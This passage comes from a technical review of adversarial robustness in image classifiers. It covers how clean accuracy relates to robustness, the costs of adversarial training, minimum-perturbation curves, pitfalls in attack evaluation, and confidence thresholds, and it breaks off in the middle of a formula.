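Rozsa and colleagues and Su and colleagues tested many of the same designs, including AlexNet, two VGG networks and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, so the choice of models is unlikely to fully explain their opposite results. A search along one straight line can overstate the minimum perturbation, perhaps more for some designs than for others. Su and colleagues recalculated the gradient after every step and adjusted the attack's settings to find the smallest change they could. They also aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, so they measured the distance to one class, while most of the attacks by Rozsa and colleagues accepted any wrong label.

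One-step attacks can make models look far more robust than they are. The designs that Jung and colleagues chose by clean accuracy scored 64% under the one-step attack and 19% under APGD, both with a budget of 1/255. A positive correlation between clean accuracy and robustness under a one-step attack may therefore show only that more accurate models are harder to fool with a weak attack. Designs that resisted the one-step attack on one image collection also tended to resist it on the others, but for the other, stronger attacks this correlation was near zero or negative.

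The size of the attack budget can determine how strongly clean and robust accuracy correlate, whichever models are compared. The correlation is exactly 1 at a budget of zero, where the two accuracies are equal, and it stays close to 1 at very small budgets. At large budgets, every standard model has robust accuracy near zero, so the models barely differ in robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, a small network trained on unmodified Fashion-MNIST images had a clean accuracy of 91.6% but classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. That budget is about 25/255, three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

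Robust accuracy counts ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by an attack, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. For this reason alone, the two tend to be positively correlated in a group of models that includes some poor classifiers. Rozsa et al. and Su et al. avoided this effect by attacking only images that the models had classified correctly. The accuracy figures in Cubuk et al. and Jung et al. include the effect.

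### How adversarial training works and what it costs

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead reduces the highest loss that an attack can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all changes δ no larger than ε.

Developers approximate the maximum with an attack, usually PGD. In Durgule's version, the attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each of 20 steps, it moves every pixel by a quarter of the budget in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the edge of that range. The network then trains on the original and altered images, weighted equally. The attack has to run again each time the image comes up in training because the network has changed. This adds 20 gradient calculations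 per image to each pass through the data.

Durgule trained the same small network in three ways and attacked each version with PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images only | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The more accurate a version was on clean images, the less robust it was at the budget of 0.1. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 or 7.2 percentage points, and training at 0.1 gave little protection at 0.2. The comparison holds the design and the data fixed, but it covers only one small network and one kind of attack.

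*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated how much clean accuracy was lost through adversarial training for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The rankings test models against a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, but they do not show how accurate each model would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* therefore compared each model's clean accuracy with the published figure for a standard model of the same design. About half of the models had no such figure, so a closely related design was used for those.

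| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to standard model, in points | Gap where the design is identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

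Only two of the adversarially trained models were more accurate than their standard counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The gap may reflect other differences in training as well as adversarial training, because the standard figures come from other developers, who used their own recipes. About a quarter of the L-infinity models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also used extra training data, which could have narrowed the gap.

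The clean accuracy lost in making a model robust appears to be shrinking for the best models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. The ten most robust models in that ranking average 93.7% on clean images, still 5.9 points below the best standard model. Tsipras and colleagues show in Theorem 2.1 that some loss can be unavoidable, but whether this holds for photographs remains open.

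Standard training still leaves new models with almost no robustness at the usual attack budgets. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, trained networks on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, and added a loss term that draws images of the same class together inside the network. Classification tests in the earlier rounds of experiments found near-zero accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, although compact, well-separated classes might be expected to make attacks harder. In those rounds, competing methods without the term reached about 71% clean accuracy. RobustBench uses half that attack budget for ImageNet, so the result does not show how the networks would score in its ranking.

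### Accuracy as a guide to the RobustBench rankings

Accuracy is a much better guide to robustness when every model compared has had adversarial training. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, list clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 for 19 such CIFAR-10 models, most of them from RobustBench. They did not calculate the correlation between the two, but their figures give a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Kendall correlation of 0.68. In 27 of the 171 pairs of models, or about one in six, the more accurate model is less robust.

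Each extra point of clean accuracy goes with about 1.9 extra points of robust accuracy. Ordinary mistakes lower both figures, but they don't fully explain the link, because more accurate models also tend to keep a larger share of their correct answers under attack. That share is 73% for the model with the highest robust accuracy and 45% for the model with the lowest.

One of the exceptions would mislead anyone who chose by clean accuracy:

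| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy predicted from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, trained by Ding and colleagues | 84.36% | 41.44% | 49% |
| ResNet-18, trained by Addepalli and colleagues | 80.24% | 51.06% | 41% |

The last column comes from the straight line that best fits all 19 models. The line predicts that the WideResNet will be 8 points ahead under attack, but it is 10 points behind. It gets 412 more of the 10,000 test images right under normal conditions and 962 fewer under attack. Chance in the choice of test images could account for only a point or two of that difference. The two models' robustness-perturbation curves must cross at a perturbation size below 8/255, as in Biggio and Roli's hypothetical example.

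The correlation is weaker still among models with similar clean accuracy. Seven of the 19 models have clean accuracies between 84% and 88%. Their robust accuracies range from 41% to 61%, and the correlation among them is only 0.51, although seven models are too few to measure it precisely. This helps explain how Cubuk and colleagues found both a strong correlation across all their networks and a 22-point spread among the accurate ones. People often have to choose between models whose clean accuracies are this close.

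ImageNet models show similar differences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255. A Swin-B network had a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a robust accuracy of 38.8%, while a ConvNeXt-S network had 75.0% and 53.6%. With that many images, each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so the difference in clean accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference of about 15 points in robust accuracy is too large for that.

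Adding a few standard models to such a comparison can remove or reverse the correlation. Bunzel gives reference clean accuracies of 93.0%, 95.3% and 96.0% for three standard CIFAR-10 networks. If each has a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, which is typical of standard training, adding the most accurate one to the 19 models lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.87 to 0.15, and adding all three lowers it to −0.22. Two researchers could therefore report opposite trends even if they used the same attack, the same budget and nearly the same models.

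The correlation of 0.87 also depends on how models get into RobustBench. Developers submit models designed to be robust, usually after comparing them with earlier entries, and a method that damages both accuracy and robustness has little chance of being published. The ranking is good evidence about defences that researchers consider successful, but weaker evidence about a model trained for some other purpose and tested only for clean accuracy.

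### Random and optimised patches

The kind of change to the image matters as well as the kind of training. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested 127 ImageNet models with square patches that cover about 5% of the picture, like a sticker on an object. They optimised ten patches to make three older networks label images as a chosen object, such as a banana or a cup. They pasted these patches onto 5,000 images at random positions and angles, and compared the results with those for random patches.

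Accuracy under random patches was nearly a linear function of clean accuracy. The correlation was lower under the optimised patches. Adversarially trained models were more accurate under these patches than their clean accuracy would suggest, although their training had covered small changes to every pixel rather than large changes in one place.

Pintor and colleagues give detailed figures for 12 models not used to make the patches, and the Pearson correlation among these is still about 0.88. But there are large exceptions. The accuracy of a network designed to cope with small shifts of the image fell from 56.6% to 19.1%, while that of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had lower clean accuracy, fell only from 53.5% to 38.5%. The patches were also the same for every model. An attacker who optimised a patch against each model separately would probably lower accuracy further, and the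 correlation might be different.

### What accuracy predicts within one training method

If developers keep the training method and make the network larger or deeper, clean accuracy and robustness often rise together. Su and colleagues found this within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, where deeper networks took slightly larger L-infinity changes to fool and were generally more accurate. Their overall trend, in which more accurate models were less robust, came from differences between families.

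*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a similar comparison for adversarial training with several budgets at once. With the same settings, a ResNet-18 scored 92.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 43.5% under attack at 8/255, while a larger WideResNet-28-10 scored 94.2% and 48.3%. Giving clean images twice the weight in training raised both networks' clean accuracy by less than a point, but accuracy under attack rose by 1.4 points for the ResNet and fell by 1.6 for the WideResNet. These small gains in clean accuracy therefore did not predict whether accuracy under attack would rise or fall.

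Differences in the training objective can make clean and robust accuracy diverge further. Ngnawé and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same set-up but different forms of adversarial training. The network with the highest clean accuracy, 81.9%, had the lowest robust accuracy, 36.9%. The most robust network had 80.7% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy. It was trained with TRADES, which explicitly balances correct answers on clean images against stable answers under attack.

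Two models can also differ by 5.9 points in clean accuracy and be almost equally robust to the same attack. Cubuk and colleagues trained their best design on an equal mix of clean images and images altered by PGD. It scored 93.2% on clean images and 50.1% under PGD at 8/255. An earlier model by Madry and colleagues, trained only on altered images, scored 87.3% and 50.0%.

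## Measuring how much change it takes to reverse a decision

Two models can have the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy at 8/255 but behave very differently at other budgets. To compare models at every budget, researchers measure the minimum perturbation d(x) of each input x, the size of the smallest change that makes the model's answer wrong. If the model already gets x wrong, d(x) is 0.

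The robustness-perturbation curve plots ρ(ε), the share of test inputs whose distance d(x) is greater than the budget ε, so ρ(0) is the clean accuracy.

The area under the curve equals the mean minimum perturbation. An input with a d(x) of 5/255 counts as correct at every budget below 5/255 and as wrong from there on. In a test set of n inputs, it adds a strip of height 1/n and length 5/255 to the area. Adding up all the strips gives

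∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) Σ d(xᵢ), with the integral running from zero upwards.

Inputs that the model already misclassifies add nothing to the area, so the area equals the clean accuracy multiplied by the mean d(x) of the correctly classified inputs. A less accurate model can therefore have a larger area if its correct decisions are harder to reverse on average.

### Four models on ten images

Suppose four models classify the same ten images. The table gives their minimum perturbations in the L-infinity norm, in steps of 1/255.

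| Model | d(x) for the ten images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 12/255 | Mean d(x) | Median d(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 0, nine at 1 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | two at 0, eight at 10 | 80% | 80% | 0% | 8.0 | 10 |
| C | two at 0, three at 2, five at 9 | 80% | 50% | 0% | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| D | two at 0, four at 4, four at 20 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 9.6 | 4 |

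Model A has the highest clean accuracy, but a change of a single step reverses every right answer it gives. Model B makes one more mistake on clean images, but all eight of its right answers stay right under a change of 8/255. Anyone who expected manipulated images would prefer B despite its lower clean accuracy.

Models C and D have the same clean accuracy, so a clean test cannot distinguish them. At a budget of 8/255, C has 50% accuracy and D has 40%, but at 12/255, D has 40% and C has 0%. The lead changes more than once as the budget grows. D is ahead from 2/255 up to 4/255, C from 4/255 up to 9/255, and D again from 9/255 up to 20/255.

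A single summary figure doesn't settle which model is more robust either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends the mean or median distance as the most useful single number when an attack has no size limit. Here D has a much higher mean, because its decisions on four images are very hard to reverse, but C has the higher median.

### Searching for the smallest change

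A linear classifier checks whether w·x + b is above or below zero. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that an input's exact distance to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the size of w. The size of w is the sum of its entries' absolute values for perturbations measured in L-infinity, and its ordinary length for those measured in L2. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak features gives each a weight of 1/10,000. These weights sum to 1 and have a length of 0.01, so an input whose average is 0.03 on the correct side of zero has a d(x) of 0.03 in L-infinity and 3 in L2.

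Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers search for the smallest change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe a search that adapts APGD, the self-adjusting gradient attack, to this purpose:

1. Estimate how far away the boundary is by treating the network as if it were linear near the input. If the logit margin is 2 and the sum of the absolute values in its gradient is 100, the estimate is 0.02, or about 5/255.
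2. Take gradient steps towards a wrong answer without going further than this radius. If the model still answers correctly, enlarge the radius and continue.
3. When the model answers wrongly, record the perturbation and shrink the radius towards its size, so that the search looks for something smaller.
4. Repeat with ever finer adjustments, and from time to time halve the step size and restart from the best perturbation so far. At the end, return the smallest one on record.

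On one image, for example, the search might find no change within 5/255 that reverses the decision. After enlarging the radius, it might find one at 6.6/255, then find none within 6/255, and finish with one at 6.2/255.

The perturbation of 6.2/255 makes the model fail, so it is an upper bound on the true minimum, d(x). The true minimum could be smaller, because the search may have followed the gradient toward a distant part of the boundary and missed a nearer one. Since this holds for every image, the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every budget, and the measured area is at least as large as the true area.

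Because a search can only overestimate the distance needed to reverse a decision, we can combine searches by keeping the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. If one search returns 5/255 and 9/255 for two images and another returns 7/255 and 6/255, the combined distances are 5/255 and 6/255. Their mean is 5.5/255, lower than the mean from either search alone. Scionis and colleagues call the curve that combines all available attacks the attack frontier.

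Each search runs for up to 500 steps, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so several searches can use thousands of passes per image. This is one reason for interest in the model's confidence as a faster substitute for d(x).

### Rankings at one budget and along the whole curve

Risse and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should compare whole curves. They examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences. Twelve reported results at only one budget, five used a handful of budgets, and only five considered a full range.

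They then tested five small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same design but were trained differently. The table shows robust accuracy, converted from the error rates they reported.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Loss based on provable bounds | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with wide margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
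| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four networks trained for robustness, the one with plain adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so a developer could make either this network or a competitor look best by choosing among them.

Risse and colleagues also proved that the number of crossings has no limit in principle. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers with perfect clean accuracy such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

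The proof uses only points on a line and two classifiers, each with a single cut-off. One class lies to the left of both cut-offs and the other lies to the right. If the cut-offs are far apart, small changes can fool the classifier with the left cut-off only on points in the left class, and the other classifier only on points in the right class. Moving the points of one class therefore changes only one classifier's curve, so the two curves can cross any number of times.

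A whole curve can also reveal that a network was trained too narrowly for the test. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to resist changes of up to 0.1, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. The researchers suggested that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond that limit, which would produce a good score at 0.1 but little protection against larger changes.

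#### The 2026 comparison of 30 defences

Scionis and colleagues measured full curves for 30 models trained for robustness, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They used four norms: L2, L-infinity, L0 (the number of values changed) and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

Scionis and colleagues counted each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. A program chose combinations from a pool of seven search methods, with random restarts and versions aimed at particular wrong classes, using at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. At each step, it added queries where they would most reduce the gap between the combined curve and the attack frontier per query. The program chose the combinations using 17 of the models, and the researchers checked them on the other 13.

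They compared the combinations with AutoAttack, the test behind RobustBench. AutoAttack consists of two versions of APGD, each designed to increase a different loss; FAB, which searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary; and Square Attack. It tests one perturbation budget at a time. The number of queries varies because AutoAttack skips images that an earlier attack has already broken. Under the L-infinity norm, it used 192 queries per image on the weakest of the 13 models and 6,691 on one of the strongest.

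At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack and the new combinations gave almost the same results. With 12,000 queries, the new combinations gave robust accuracies 0.2 points higher on average, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger. In L2, the new combinations found at least as many failures as AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. One ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. The published L-infinity rankings therefore seem close to what current gradient attacks can find, but some L2 scores for ImageNet models are too high.

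The models' ranking depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. All 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places across L-infinity budgets. Part of this movement comes from models with high clean accuracy, which lead at very small budgets and fall behind as the budget grows.

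Two of the CIFAR-10 models show how misleading a single budget can be. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the Maini model had a slightly larger area under the curve.

#### An index without a chosen budget

Scionis and colleagues built an imaginary best model so that they could rank real models without choosing a budget. For each image, they assigned this model the largest distance found for any real model, and they called the resulting curve the defense frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier.

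Suppose models C and D misclassify the same two images, and the four images at 20/255 for D are among the five at 9/255 for C. The larger of the two distances is then 20/255 for four images, 9/255 for one, 4/255 for three and 0 for the two misclassified images. The mean over all ten is 10.1/255. The index is 5.1/10.1, or 50%, for C and 9.6/10.1, or 95%, for D.

The index divides every model's area by the same number, so it ranks models exactly as the mean minimum perturbation does. It does not require a chosen budget because it weights all perturbation sizes equally, up to the largest that any model in the comparison withstands. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it may not suit a user who expects only small changes. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area does not show where along the curve a model is strong, and they advise users to consider which sizes matter to them.

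Another measure counts only the part of the curve where the model is still useful. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, take the area under the curve up to the budget where accuracy first drops below a chosen minimum. They give the example of a mail sorter that costs more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5%, so how its accuracy declines below 95% makes no practical difference.

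The choice of minimum accuracy can change which model scores higher. If users need at least 50% accuracy, C scores 5.1/255 and D only 3.2/255, because D's accuracy drops to 40% at 4/255. D scores higher if they need 60% (3.2/255 to C's 1.6/255) or only 40% (9.6/255 to C's 5.1/255). In tests on CIFAR images with a minimum of 70%, McCoppin and colleagues found that adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5 gave a higher score than training with larger budgets. The larger budgets helped mainly where accuracy was already below 70%, and they reduced accuracy where it was above 70%.

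### How a weak search makes a model look robust

The most serious danger in all these measurements is that the search may miss changes that exist. Suppose changes of 1/255 are enough to make model A fail, but a poor search finds none smaller than 10/255. A's measured robust accuracy at 8/255 is then 90% instead of 0%, and A appears to beat B on both clean and manipulated images.

A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. For instance, a defence might round pixel values, so that tiny changes to the input don't affect the output and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls, but an attacker who estimates the slope another way can still succeed.

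Carlini and colleagues drew up a list of checks after many published defences had collapsed under re-examination. Several of them use facts that must hold for any competent attack:

- A larger budget must never lower the attack's success rate. With no limit on size, success must reach 100%, since an attacker can replace the image with one from another class.
- At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guess. A higher accuracy there means that the attack is faulty.
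- Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference. If it helps, the original search stopped too early.
- Attacks that take many steps should beat those that take one, and attacks with access to the gradients should beat those without. If random search finds failures that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend designing attacks for the specific defence and combining attacks image by image. If one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is zero, though it would be 50% measured with either attack alone. They warn that these checks are neither necessary nor sufficient, so an ineffective defence could pass all of them.

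AutoAttack was an attempt to build a strong test routine. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. A fixed set of attacks can still miss failures. Talluri reports that a later attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by correcting a problem in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the search.

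#### Planting a failure for the attack to find

Carlini and colleagues check for signs that something has gone wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples. The procedure replaces the last layer of the defended network and keeps the rest. For each test image, it generates random altered versions, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge, then trains the new layer to separate the two groups into different classes.

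If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge version is an adversarial example within the budget. Researchers then run their original attack on this altered network. If the attack cannot find these examples, there is little reason to trust the robust accuracy it produced for the real defence.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences and required an attack to succeed on 95% of images. The original attacks fell short of this for 11 defences. In one case, the attack found a planted failure for only 4% of images. The researchers traced this to a programming mistake that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After they corrected it and increased the attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on every image in the test, and the robust accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.15% to about 1%.

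Another defence included a detector meant to reject manipulated images, and its reported robust accuracy was 99%. That figure came from an attack that ignored the detector. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, since two flawed evaluations passed. The first used a sound attack but set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because the predicted label is always correct in the planted problem. In the second evaluation, the planted failures were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images.

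The same limits apply to the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues. All their attacks rely on gradients, and they state that their results may not be faithful for defences that hide gradients. Their attack frontier is also only the best result from their own pool of attacks, so a combination within 1% of it can still be far from the true minimum if every attack in the pool misses the same failures.

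### Counting failures, sampling noise and counting queries

The minimum perturbation measures how near the closest failure is, but not how many failures there are. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. The model's robust accuracy would still be zero, the same as with no defence. They introduced a measure called adversarial sparsity to detect the difference.

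For L-infinity perturbations, the calculation begins with a random change that moves every colour value up or down by the full budget. An attack may then choose the direction for some randomly selected values, while the others stay as they are. The sparsity of an image is the number of values the attack must control before the model fails, averaged over 100 random starts. A higher number means that failures are rarer. (For L2 perturbations, the corresponding measure is the average angle between a random direction and the nearest failure.)

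The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, at a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Values the attack must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0% | 57 |
| Feature squeezing (coarser colour values) | 88% | 0% | 60 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 0% | 78 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0% | 81 |
| Training on patchworks of several images | 92% | 0% | 105 |
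| Adversarial training | 81% | 47% | 277 |

JPEG compression and smoothing remove some failures, but strong attacks break both completely. Neither increased sparsity in L2. Training on patchworks improved clean accuracy and nearly doubled sparsity but left robust accuracy at zero. These gains do not protect against an attacker with full access to the model, who needs only one failure. They could matter against someone who can control only part of the image or try only a few changes.

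Sparsity is harder to interpret when robust accuracies differ, because Olivier and Raj measured it only on images for which an attack succeeded. One adversarially trained model had a higher robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 (66% versus 47%) but a lower sparsity (202 versus 277). They suggest that better training protects the images that had the fewest failures around them, which leaves only the images with more failures in the average and lowers it even though the model has improved.

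#### The probability of failure under random noise

For accidental disturbances, the relevant figure is the probability that random noise of a given size causes an error. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, compared this with the success of attacks. Except at large sizes, noise caused errors on far fewer images than attacks of the same size did, even with 700,000 random perturbations tried per image. If none of those perturbations causes an error on an image, the probability that noise of that size will cause one is very likely below about four in a million.

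Rossolini also measured how isolated the failures found by attacks are. He added random noise that leaned slightly towards a successful attack, and scaled it to the attack's size. For ImageNet pictures, the part pointing towards the attack was only about 5% as long as the random part. On a ResNet-50 at 8/255, a 20-step PGD attack succeeded on practically every image, but noise leaning towards its result caused an error only 3.1% of the time. The one-step fast gradient sign attack succeeded on 91% of images, and the corresponding noise caused an error 14.4% of the time.

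The stronger attack thus found failures in narrower regions, which accidental noise would be less likely to hit. An attack success rate of 100% is therefore poor evidence about how often such noise will cause mistakes. Random trials that find no mistakes are also poor evidence that an attack will fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

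#### CLEVER and query counts

CLEVER, a score introduced by researchers at IBM in 2018, estimates the minimum perturbation without running an attack. If the logit margin is 2 and no perturbation can reduce it faster than 100 per unit of distance, reversing the answer takes a change of at least 0.02. CLEVER estimates this maximum rate by sampling gradients at random points near the input and extrapolating from the largest ones.

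An attack overestimates d(x) when it misses a nearby failure. CLEVER aims at a lower bound on d(x) but doesn't guarantee one, because it relies on samples and overestimates d(x) when they miss a steep region. For example, a network whose scores are flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps between, can have small sampled gradients even though the decision boundary is close. McCoppin and colleagues note that later work used gradient masking to construct such cases, in which attacks succeeded despite a good CLEVER score.

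Effort can also mean the number of queries an attacker needs. This measure suits black-box attacks because a service can limit or charge for requests. Carlini and colleagues say that such attacks often take far more queries than white-box ones, sometimes over 100,000 per image. But the count depends on the attack as well as the model, and a more efficient attack can make an earlier count obsolete. For language models, researchers often count attempts instead of measuring distance, because the size of a change to a text is hard to define.

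### The choice of norm and changes to the right answer

The minimum perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it, and a model can be robust under one norm and weak under another. The table gives the Defense Optimality Index that Scionis and colleagues calculated for five CIFAR-10 models, each trained differently.

| Developers | Norm used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
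| Gowal and colleagues | L-infinity | 36% | 26% | 54% | 88% |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | L2 | 50% | 64% | 82% | 55% |
| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 63% | 82% | 74% | 43% |
| Zhong and colleagues | L0 | 72% | 17% | 20% | 14% |
| Maini and colleagues | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 65% | 60% | 60% | 46% |

The model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first of 20 models in L-infinity, but 14th in L1 and 16th in L2. Training against three norms at once gave more even results but did not reach the top in any of them.

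Whether two curves cross also depends on the norm. Risse and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve by a constant factor. But this factor differs between classifiers, so two curves can cross in L2 but not in L-infinity.

None of these norms describes what a real attacker can do. Rotating a picture by a few degrees keeps its content the same but changes many pixel values by large amounts, so the change is large in every norm. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness in a norm does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they argue that a model without even this limited robustness will almost certainly fail in realistic settings too. A small d(x) is therefore more informative than a large one.

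Large perturbations may also change the right answer. Like Yang and colleagues, Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between differently labelled images. In samples of 10,000 images, this distance was 0.88 for MNIST and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They concluded that a perturbation limit of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST but impossible for the traffic signs.

For the closest pair of traffic signs, the difficulty starts when the perturbation size reaches half the distance between them, about 0.035 or 9/255, because the image midway between them then counts as a perturbed version of both. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is just below this limit.

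Areas and means are especially sensitive to this problem because they count robustness to changes of every size, including changes so large that it is no longer clear what a wrong answer is. Carlini and colleagues say that L-infinity noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. One remedy is to cap each distance at the largest change that reliably leaves the right answer the same. With a cap of 8/255, the mean would be 4.6/255 for model C and 4.8/255 for model D, which would remove almost all of D's lead.

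## Using a confidence threshold to reject manipulated inputs

A system built on a classifier can accept only the answers whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold, and reject the rest or send them to a person. This removes many ordinary mistakes, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. But the threshold gives a standard model no protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence, and training methods designed for this problem have only partly solved it.

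### Coverage and error among accepted answers

Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers the system accepts. Suppose a model classifies ten photographs with confidences of 99%, 98%, 97%, 96%, 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 60% and 55%, and that the answers at 85% and 55% are wrong. Accepting only answers with at least 90% confidence, instead of all ten, lowers coverage from 100% to 60% and the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to zero.

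| Threshold | Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |
| 60% | 9 | 90% | 1 | 11% |
| 90% | 6 | 60% | 0 | 0% |

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) reports results for a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10. If the model classifies only the 80% of images on which it is most confident, it makes errors on about 0.5% of the images.

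Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a confidence threshold to work. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A threshold can still work well for a model whose confidence is always too high, if the model has higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

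A common measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten photographs form 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer has higher confidence in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

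### Setting the threshold from clean images

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) set the confidence threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass it. For example, if a model classifies 900 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, they set the threshold so that at most nine of those 900 have confidence below it. They don't use attacked images to choose the threshold, because a developer can't know in advance which attack the system will face.

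A threshold set to keep about 99% of the right answers catches few ordinary mistakes. The standard CIFAR-10 model that Stutz and colleagues tested got 8.3% of clean images wrong, and 7.4% of those whose answers were accepted. If the threshold rejected exactly 1% of the right answers, it rejected about one in eight of the wrong ones. They also tried keeping 98% or 95% of the right answers, but this improved the results only slightly and rejected many more clean images.

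### Robust error with a threshold

To measure errors under attack, Stutz and colleagues adapted robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, to models that can reject inputs. Let c(x) be the model's confidence on input x, f(x) its answer, y the correct label and τ the threshold. The confidence-thresholded robust error is

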